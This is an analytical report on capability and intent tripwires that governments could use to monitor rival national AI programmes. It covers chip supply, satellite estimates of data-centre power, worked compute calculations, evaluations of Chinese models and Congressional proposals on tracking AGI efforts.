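# Capability and intent tripwires in monitoring national AI programmes

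## What the two kinds of tripwire are and who uses them

In the monitoring of national artificial intelligence (AI) programmes, a tripwire is a sign that a government chooses in advance and ties to a response. The sign can concern either what a rival can do or what it intends to do. A capability tripwire might trip when a rival's largest data centre passes a certain size. An intent tripwire might trip when evidence shows that the rival's leaders have ordered a crash programme, a state-directed effort to reach the most advanced AI as fast as possible and before anyone else. Intelligence officers argued over the distinction between capability and intent in the early Cold War, and the US Congress has recently begun to write it into its instructions on AI, so far without public thresholds.

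### Terms from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses them in nearly every domain. Neither term has an agreed test, so two analysts can study the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

Developers train a modern AI system by running vast amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers and changing those numbers little by little until the output improves. Training needs computing power, or compute, which analysts measure in chips, megawatts of electricity or the total operations in a training run. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) gives advanced chips special attention because they let developers train the largest models at speeds and scales that might otherwise be impossible.

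Automated AI research is the stage at which AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. It could shorten the time between a warning sign and its consequences, so annual reports may be too slow for a programme whose AI improves itself month by month.

### Indicators and tripwires

An indicator is an observable fact that makes a hypothesis about something hidden more or less likely. Suppose satellite images show a large electrical substation being built beside a row of unmarked halls. The substation makes it more likely that the halls will hold chips for training advanced AI, although an aluminium smelter would need one too. Analysts express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In a hypothetical case where 90 per cent of large AI sites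 and 30 per cent of other candidate sites have such a substation, the ratio is 3, and an analyst who began at even odds should move to three to one. Even a striking observation barely changes the odds if its ratio is near 1.

A tripwire is an indicator with a threshold and a planned response. "The rival is building large data centres" is only an indicator. A tripwire based on it might be "If any one AI site in the rival's territory draws more than two gigawatts, the intelligence chief briefs the cabinet within a week." Officials who set both the threshold and the response beforehand find it harder to change the threshold when the news is unwelcome. The response can be as mild as a closer look or a diplomatic question, or as severe as the sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance.

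A tripwire can trip when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or fail to trip when something is wrong, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold in the example to one gigawatt would reduce misses but cause more false alarms over ordinary commercial computing.

AI companies use the word "tripwire" differently from governments. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer tests its own model and promises stronger safeguards, or a delay, once the model shows a named dangerous capability. A government uses a tripwire to monitor a foreign programme that it usually cannot test and whose owner may hide it, and the monitoring government is responsible for the response.

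### Capability, intent and commitment

Capability is what a programme can do now or could do within a stated time. For example, a programme might be able within twelve months to carry out a training run ten times larger than any so far. The time limit makes the claim checkable, since almost any rich state could do almost anything eventually.

The term "capability" came to AI from military intelligence by way of the CIA. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an essay from the agency's early years, Smith defined capabilities as courses of action within a foreign state's power that would affect US security interests if carried out. Smith distinguished listing what a state can do, which analysts could teach and refine, from forecasting what it will do, which also called for "divination". The essay also separates gross capability, which ignores any opposition, from net capability,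 which allows for it, and this distinction carries over well to AI. A rival may have enough chips on paper for a huge training run, but far fewer in working order after export controls or sabotage. Tripwires for gross and net capability will trip at different times, so whoever sets one should state which it measures.

Intent is what a government aims to do with its programme. An example would be a secret directive from a head of government to reach superintelligence before any rival and use it for military advantage. Smith cautioned that national objectives change, sometimes without a change of government, and that a state can pursue several conflicting objectives at once. A large state may therefore have no single intent for an analyst to identify.

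A commitment is a costly or hard-to-reverse step that binds a government to a course, such as a budget, a law or a reorganisation. For example, a government makes a commitment when it passes a five-year budget for a single state AGI laboratory and moves the country's leading researchers into it. In this report, a promise of restraint is called a pledge, not a commitment.

Intent and commitment can each exist without the other. A leader may believe in AGI and tell colleagues so, but fund nothing. An intent tripwire would correctly trip in that case, perhaps years before there was anything to respond to. A government might also build a dozen giant data centres for commercial services, regional jobs and general insurance against falling behind, without having made any decision about AGI. Its successors would then have most of the means for a crash programme and could decide to pursue AGI at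 short notice. A commitment tripwire would detect only the second case. An analyst who files both cases under "intent" loses the distinction between them.

### Threat as capability multiplied by intent

The political scientist J. David Singer joined the two halves in a formula in 1958. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a familiar adage of defence analysts to Singer's paper *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, where it runs:

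Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies its two factors, the product is zero if either factor is zero. A state can therefore calm a rival by giving up its weapons or by convincingly giving up its aim. Singer was writing about disarmament and worked on capability, proposing that states transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. The Cold War ended through a change in intent; as Greenhough points out, the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent but not the capability.

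Both factors are estimates, so a mistake about either can leave a government too alarmed or too reassured. They also have no units, and multiplying them into a single score can hide important differences between programmes. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, a programme with capability 0.9 and intent 0.1 scores 0.09, and so does a programme with capability 0.1 and intent 0.9. The first might be a powerful AI industry under a government content with commercial growth. The second might be a determined government with hardly any chips. A watcher would want a tripwire on policy changes in the first case and on chip deliveries in the second, which is a good reason to keep the two kinds of tripwire separate.

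Singer's formula fits AI poorly in one respect, because a programme that lost control of its own system could do great harm with an intent factor of zero. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, ask for warning of both a new technology's emergence and its unintended applications, which Singer's intent factor does not cover.

Warning analysts, who alert leaders to an attack or other shock while they can still act, work by the rule that neither capability nor intent is enough on its own. A list of everything a state is capable of doing would be endless. Smith observed that Britain could certainly conquer Iceland, but nobody needed an estimate of that possibility. To shorten the list, Smith let analysts drop a capability if using it would serve none of the state's objectives, if it would go against the political, moral or psychological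 compulsions on the state's rulers, or if its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. These are all judgements about intent, and they can be badly wrong. Smith noted that few people would have expected the Yugoslav leader Tito to turn against Stalin.

Monitoring intent alone works no better than monitoring capability alone. A government that wants superintelligence but has no chips is not an urgent problem, and an analyst who feels sure of a rival's aims may stop counting what the rival has built. Evidence about capability and evidence about intent also inform each other. States seldom pay for a vast military build-up with no thought of using it, so in military warning a build-up is strong evidence of intent. The inference is weaker for AI because data centres have many profitable uses unrelated to a race.

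### Who has the job

In the United States, this work falls first to the intelligence agencies. In the foreword to its 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community describes its role as providing "early warnings and indicators of changes to adversary intent and capabilities". On some subjects the agencies assess capability and intent separately. They judged that Iran had space-launch vehicles before the war of early 2026 from which it could develop a viable intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so". On Taiwan, they reported that China was making steady but uneven progress on the forces needed to seize the island, and separately that its leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification.

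Their treatment of Chinese AI is less detailed. In one sentence, the U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The first claim is a judgement of capability and the second of intent, and the public text does not explain the basis for the second. Leadership could mean the best models, the widest use or the largest exports. The supporting detail is about adoption at scale, which the agencies attribute to China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The passage on AI mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, so it does not settle the dispute over whether China is racing towards them.

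The estimate of intent has also barely changed. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2025 edition already described a national strategy to make China the most influential AI power by 2030. When Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the new edition to the Senate, she repeated its judgement that China was the most capable competitor but left out the 2030 aim (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

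Congress gave the Pentagon a more specific assignment in Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on US defence policy, which took effect in December 2025. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the committee must assess the possible "technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" of adversaries in their use of AI, including "any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence".

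Of these words, "technological" concerns capability, and "operational" mostly does too, since it covers what armed forces can do with AI in the field. "Doctrinal" comes closest to intent, because doctrine sets out how a military means to fight, but it bears on soldiers' use of AI and hardly at all on whether a country's leaders want AGI. The later phrase does cover leaders' intent. "Pursuit" implies an aim, while "development" is activity that an observer might detect, and heavy spending on it would count as commitment. However, Congress joined the two with "or" and did not ask the committee to report on them separately.

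Congress also did not define AGI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier draft had described it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Section 1535 contains no thresholds either. The committee must develop options for defending against adversaries' advanced AI, but it does not have to decide which observation would trigger an option. Somebody could later build tripwires from the assessment Congress has ordered. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

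US Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a more permanent design in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create a standing analytical cell under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to continuously monitor progress by China and other adversaries towards AGI and advanced military AI. The cell would draw on classified reporting from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency and write classified assessments at least once a year. It would also keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, covering their key people, institutional ties, supply dependencies and estimated timelines.

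The amendment's most useful idea for designing tripwires is a set of defined tiers of AGI, so that intelligence collectors would know what to look for. Harrigan wanted the tiers to describe abilities that matter for national security, including cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, strategic deception, model autonomy and research that produces still more powerful AI. The amendment also defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including self-improvement. The draft wording that Kraus quotes required only the potential to match human intelligence, so a Chinese system could meet that definition without meeting the amendment's.

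The proposal contains nearly everything needed for a capability tripwire but almost nothing for an intent tripwire. The tiers could serve as capability thresholds, and Harrigan separately called for war games and government response plans, though without tying specific tiers to specific responses. None of the cell's listed duties concerns what China's leaders want, so an analyst would have to infer that from the records of people and institutions. Analysts in Beijing would also be interested in the clause under which the Pentagon was to assess the value of its own centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI. Such a study is a weak indicator of American intent, while a budget for the project would be a commitment.

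Other proposals are similar. Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) had already sought a Pentagon initiative to analyse topics including China's "pursuit of advanced artificial intelligence". The advocacy group With Honor (2026) listed a Senate proposal to add progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military.

It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted the Harrigan amendment. The June text shows only that its sponsor offered it, because the Rules Committee decides which submitted amendments reach the floor. The House passed its version of the 2027 defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed on 14 July with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, and MeriTalk described the chamber as still at an impasse after the House vote. At that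 point the standing cell and the tiers were proposals without legal force.

Far less is publicly known about how China monitors American AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US government and private networks, but its account of Chinese hacking does not single out AI laboratories. It also describes Beijing as deeply suspicious of Washington's intentions. The closest parallel is missile defence. The agencies expect adversaries to study American plans for a homeland missile shield, partly to judge US intentions, and they think Chinese officials probably fear that the shield would make Washington more willing to start military action in a crisis. If the agencies are right, Chinese officials are inferring intent from a capability that the United States has not finished building. They may also infer intent from American data centres, but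 this is conjecture.

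## Setting and observing capability tripwires

A government that wants an advanced AI model has to obtain chips, build and power a place to run them, and spend weeks or months on training. It can then test the finished model and use it, perhaps to help design the next one. Outsiders can look for signs of each stage. The early signs give the most notice but reveal little about what the model will be able to do. Tests of the finished model measure its abilities directly but come later.

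### Chip purchases and production

Countries in the supply chain for advanced chips can see a rival's programme earliest, because their customs records, export licences and bank reports show large orders before the buyer has installed anything. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which surveys ten ways to detect violations of a future AI treaty, includes customs data and financial intelligence among the methods that need no consent from the suspected state. The warning can be short. The *Methodology* for the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

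Chips that a rival makes for itself leave no import record, so analysts look for the scarcest input. For Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, that is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the American market leader, has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Together, these estimates put Huawei's total computing power output at roughly 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. A tripwire on Chinese memory production would therefore be more informative at present than one on processors. By 2028 analysts would also need a tripwire on the performance of each chip, which will have started to matter more.

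Imports could increase China's AI computing power much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the older H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, so the shipment would equal about three million H100s, or nearly three times the computing power of one of the world's largest AI data centres. The monitoring government can count export licences exactly because it grants them itself, which is unusual for a capability indicator.

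Chip counts are least reliable for showing who uses the chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad, and US rules set no cap on how much a customer may rent. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonably good idea of the physical chips China makes and buys, but there is no public figure for what it rents. A tripwire on chips inside China's borders would miss all the computing power rented abroad. Chip counts also measure gross capability in Smith's sense, meaning capability before any obstacles are taken into account. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so training on them costs more than their rated speed suggests.

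### Power and construction

Anyone who can buy commercial satellite images can watch a large data centre being built. Epoch AI distinguishes AI sites from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the analysts can use the cooling capacity to estimate IT power, the power available to the computing hardware alone.

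The method also works inside China. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land in October 2023. Epoch's analysts judged the first building operational in June 2025, partly because coloured streaks in the image indicated that its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 they saw condensed vapour above that building but none above its neighbour, where a crane was still standing. In May the neighbour's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August 2026 the site had about 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

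At Horinger, land clearing came 20 months before the first computing. At Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the American company SpaceXAI, the interval was under eight months. A warning system based on Horinger's pace would have put the start of computing at Colossus 2 about a year later than it happened.

Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Much larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an implausible figure for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Estimates also change with later evidence. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded cuts in Horinger's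 estimated power, from 184 to 170 megawatts, and in its projected computing capacity, from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

The database also misses sites that nobody has found. It covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity (uncertainty range 30 to 79 per cent). Most of its entries are in the United States, where local governments publish building and air-quality permits that reveal plans years ahead. A national intelligence agency would have better images and intercepted communications, but it would have far fewer permits to work from in a closed country.

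A threshold should allow for the known error in the estimates. Suppose a cabinet wants to know about any rival site that can draw two gigawatts. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, an analyst who waits for an estimate of two gigawatts will miss about half of the sites that are exactly that large. Setting the tripwire at an estimate of 1.43 gigawatts, which is 2 divided by 1.4, would catch about nine in ten of them. It would also cause more false alarms, since a site that can draw only 1.43 gigawatts would trip it half the time.

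### Training runs and a worked example

An analyst can calculate how large a training run a site could support, even though satellite images do not show the run itself. Colossus 2 is a good test case because its owner has disclosed enough to check most of the steps. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 946 megawatts.

The first step is to divide by 1.14 to allow for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which leaves 830 megawatts. The owner's stock-market filing lists about 440,000 Nvidia chips across three construction phases, or 1.89 kilowatts of server power per chip. The phases range from 1.82 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip, but using either extreme would change the chip count by less than 6 per cent. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that a standard Nvidia rack of 72 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, or at least 1.4 kilowatts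 per chip.

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that developers use for most of the largest training runs. Together, the 440,000 chips can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the site's theoretical maximum over that period is 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations.

No training run reaches the maximum, because chips break down and spend time waiting for data from one another. A fair assumption is 35 per cent of the maximum, with a plausible range of 20 to 50 per cent. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI also share the site. The largest single run might use the whole site or, on a low assumption, a quarter of it.

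| Step | Assumption | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | Correct within a factor of 1.4 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW |
| Server power | IT power ÷ 1.14 | 830 MW | 593–1,162 MW |
| Chips | 1.89 kW of server power each | 440,000 | 314,000–616,000 |
| Peak speed | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip | 2.2 × 10²¹ per second | 1.6–3.1 × 10²¹ |
| Peak operations in 90 days | 7.776 million seconds | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.2–2.4 × 10²⁸ |
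| Operations after losses | 35% of peak (20–50%) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷–1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Operations in one run | Whole site (down to a quarter) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶–1.2 × 10²⁸ |

The top of the final range is about 20 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the site's power contributes a factor of 2, uncertainty about training efficiency 2.5, and uncertainty about how the site is divided among users 4. Sharper satellite images would therefore help less than a source who knew what the site was running. The power range is wider than necessary for Colossus 2, because its cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and its power supply about 900, both close to the figure derived from the filing. But an analyst would need the full factor of 1.4 for a foreign site known only from images.

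Even the low end of the range is 60 times the 10²⁵ operations that Wasil and colleagues gave as the approximate size of the largest training runs in 2024. At the central estimate, and ignoring differences in number format, Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in under four hours.

An analyst who knew a site's power but not its chips could make another large error. Horinger gets the equivalent of about 480 H100 chips from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets about 1,180. If a site with as much power as Colossus 2 used Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, the central estimate for a 90-day run would fall from 6 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Ranking sites by power instead of computing capacity can even change which comes first. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a 1,037-megawatt site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead of Colossus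 2. In the same month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity and put Horinger at 7 per cent of that capacity.

To learn whether a site is training a large model, a government needs evidence from closer to the site. Of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe, five work without the rival's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Energy monitoring bears most directly on training, since total electricity use limits the number of operations a site can have performed. Economists similarly compare China's reported growth with its energy consumption. Energy monitoring is coarse, however, and may catch only large violations.

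Three more methods require access for inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At the developers, inspectors could interview staff and audit training records. The last two methods rely on special chips that report their location or send an alert when somebody uses them for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors at a data centre would probably also need chips that keep activity logs, because a hall of servers looks the same whatever it is computing. Nobody has yet shown how well some of this hardware would work in practice. The methods that need access or special hardware also presuppose some agreement between the states, so a government watching an unwilling rival has only the first five.

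### Finished models

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. A foreign government can therefore test a rival's model on its own computers. It can measure how well the model performs in software engineering, hacking, science and mathematics, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and how easily a user can remove the refusals. It cannot tell from the weights how much computing power the training took or whether the developer has a better model it hasn't released.

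In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does this testing. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and the result depended heavily on who chose the tests. V4 was about as capable as two-month-old American models on the developer's selection of tests, but resembled an eight-month-old model on CAISI's selection, which the agency fixed before seeing any results.

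The difference came largely from tests that the developer had not reported, some of which were not public. V4 scored 90 per cent on a well-known public science test, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so a tripwire tied to a public score may trip too early.

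CAISI combined the scores by a method from educational testing that treats models as students sitting the same exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On the scale that CAISI used for its results, a gain of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 had about 12 times better odds on any given task.

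In *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) objects to basing policy on such gaps. Remler argues that a Chinese model that can run a hacking campaign by itself endangers Americans whether or not an American model is better at it. A focus on rankings also makes policymakers complacent when the US lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Remler plots the same hacking scores in two charts. One shows the American lead widening, and the other shows Chinese models moving up through bands of increasingly dangerous ability.

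*Red Lines* assesses seven leading Chinese developers in this way. On CyBench, a set of professional hacking exercises, models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle common, straightforward security tests but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete alone tasks that a mid-level operator might perform, and Remler expected that Chinese models could reach that level during 2026. In biology, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology questions, where the human average was 22.6 per cent. Remler found that it was still unclear how far such a score translates into a real risk of misuse, and that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons had left out Chinese models.

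The report's thresholds are approximate, and its hacking scores come from several evaluators who gave the models different tools and different subsets of the tasks. Since better tools raise a model's score on the same tasks, a model could cross a threshold just because its evaluator gave it better tools. A working tripwire would have to specify the tools along with the score.

Monitoring should also test a model's ability separately from its willingness. *Red Lines* reports that the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models on harmful biology questions fell from 98 to 6 per cent across successive versions. Even a high refusal rate gives little assurance of safety, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.

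Absolute capability thresholds make better tripwires than the gap between two countries' models, because a government can plan a response to a specific danger. The gap is still useful for estimating when a threshold will be crossed. If Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, an American model that crosses a dangerous threshold today gives roughly eight months' notice that a Chinese model will cross it, which is more notice than testing the Chinese model could give.

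Slow testing shortens the warning a tripwire gives. As of June 2026, Remler had counted only three published US government assessments of Chinese models, each released weeks or months after the model, and recommended a limit of 72 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July. One test measured whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models. Headlines concentrated on this gap, but someone responsible for a tripwire would need to know what an attacker could do with a model that succeeds about a third of the time.

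Test results also do not show where a capability came from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A model's origin does not change how dangerous it is, but it matters a good deal for forecasting, because a developer that depends on copying may fall behind if it loses access to stronger models. The committee also warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

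### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the hardest of these stages to observe from outside because it requires no new building or published product. The best evidence so far comes from what American companies and their employees choose to disclose. In August 2026, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described a company report on an unreleased model that staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* collected remarks by Anthropic employees under a heading describing them as "done coding". One of them had found that a model two versions earlier could barely code.

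Such remarks show that AI is doing more of the work, but an outsider cannot turn them into a rate of progress, because coding is only one part of research and employees have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. None of these signs has an error estimate comparable to the factor of 1.4 for electrical power. More useful measurements would include the share of a laboratory's chips that run its own research agents and the time between successive internal models. A foreign government could get either only from an insider, an intercepted message or an inspection. Chinese officials can at least read what American companies publish about themselves, whereas American officials would probably learn of the same change in a Chinese laboratory later and with less confidence.

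### Where capability tripwires fail

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and shocked financial markets and the technology industry. Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), uses R1 to argue that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American developers spent on leading models and had needed much less infrastructure, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them. The Cipher Brief, quoted by Arnold, took this to suggest that US intelligence agencies "had not gone beyond initial research to provide a warning".

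A tripwire based on data centre size would have missed R1. If the Cipher Brief was right, however, the agencies had begun to look at DeepSeek but had not followed up, and a better indicator alone would not have fixed that.

R1 did not show that computing power had stopped mattering. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, later in 2025, found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Kimi K2 Thinking then became China's most capable model, and CAISI found that it too lagged behind the leading US models. Remler reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba have acknowledged the damage from chip shortages, and quotes a co-founder of Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, as saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". A more efficient algorithm also helps a rival that has more chips to run it on. The lesson for analysts is that the absence of a very large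 cluster is weak evidence that a programme could not train a very capable model, although the presence of one is good evidence that it could.

Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold out of date. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same result, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 10²⁵ three years later, and a tripwire left at 10²⁶ would miss it. Growth in hardware can cause false alarms at the same time. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so within a year or two ordinary commercial sites pass a limit that once looked extreme. Officials could give every compute threshold an expiry date, and six months would not be too short.

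Thresholds on training compute don't count the compute developers use to run a model. R1 and other reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and giving the same model more compute at that stage can improve its results. A developer can also run many copies at once. A data centre that serves the public may look identical from above to one that runs thousands of automated researchers, and its owner could switch between the two uses without any construction.

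Work spread over many sites can escape a threshold that applies to each site separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of computing. Ten sites of 95 megawatts would have about as much power as Colossus 2. They could run a finished model, but whether they could train one together as efficiently as a single site would depend on the links between them. A threshold on the national total would help, although the estimated total would leave out any sites that analysts had missed.

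Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do this, tests of public products will give only a lower limit on American laboratories' capabilities, and the gap between that limit and their actual capabilities will widen each year.

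Outsiders can sometimes learn about unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so observers in Beijing could tell that the company had a stronger model than it was selling. American analysts have been lucky that Chinese developers publish so much. If a leading developer stopped, a tripwire based on testing its models could no longer trip, whatever the company built. Analysts should therefore treat an end to publication as a separate indicator, though a company might stop for purely commercial reasons.

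Arnold's critique brings several of these weaknesses together. Its target is MAIM, under which each state must detect a rival's approach to superintelligence in time to threaten sabotage. Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states can do so:

- Chips, computing power and data centres may not track progress, because advances in algorithms, model design and efficient use of data can matter as much.
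- Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to notice, confirm and act on.
- Development takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites, which multiplies the number of targets to watch.
- Close observation requires espionage, which can itself provoke a crisis, and the spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

False alarms and missed advances could both have grave consequences. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a race for superintelligence, when China is only building a national cloud service. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

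The usual reply is that combining several imperfect measures narrows the error. Wasil and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in the next, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one tool among several. Some evidence supports this. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on electrical power, including direct reports and estimates from cooling equipment and chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

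Combining measures works only when their errors are independent. Two independent indicators that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 give a combined ratio of 9. But a substation and a row of generators may both be there because the site is a large data centre. Once an analyst knows that, counting them separately as evidence of AI training would exaggerate the case. The Abilene sources also agreed about power, which is relatively easy to estimate. An analyst could learn nothing about the algorithm inside a building from six estimates of its megawatts. Learning about the algorithm requires other evidence, such as research papers, tests of released models, human sources and the movements of leading scientists. Arnold recommends a broader list of this kind, with clear thresholds for action.

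More measures help with poor proxies and, to some extent, with scattered laboratories. They do little about speed, because adding more monthly reports doesn't make any of them arrive sooner. The remedy for speed is to set tripwires on early signs, such as memory production or land clearing, and accept more false alarms. Those false alarms are tolerable if the planned response is a closer look, but dangerous if it is an attack.

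Extra measures may require more espionage. Commercial satellite images and tests of published models are less likely to require it, because a government can use both without breaking into anything.

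## Setting and observing intent and commitment tripwires

Outsiders cannot see a government decide on a crash programme, but carrying out that decision means briefing officials, finding money, assigning researchers and guarding secrets, and each step can leave a trace. Some traces are statements that any government might make. Others require such a large commitment that a government with modest aims would have no reason to make it. Analysts can rank these signs by how much commitment they require. A tripwire set on a sign that requires little commitment tends to give earlier notice but more false alarms.

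### Signals, indices and costs

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a state can send easily and at will, so an honest state and a deceiver can send the same one. An index is behaviour that is too harmful to the state to fake, or too closely tied to what the state really is. A president's promise to lead the world in AI is a signal. Taking a quarter of the country's AI chips from paying customers and giving them to one state laboratory is an index, because the economy bears the loss whether or not anybody abroad is watching.

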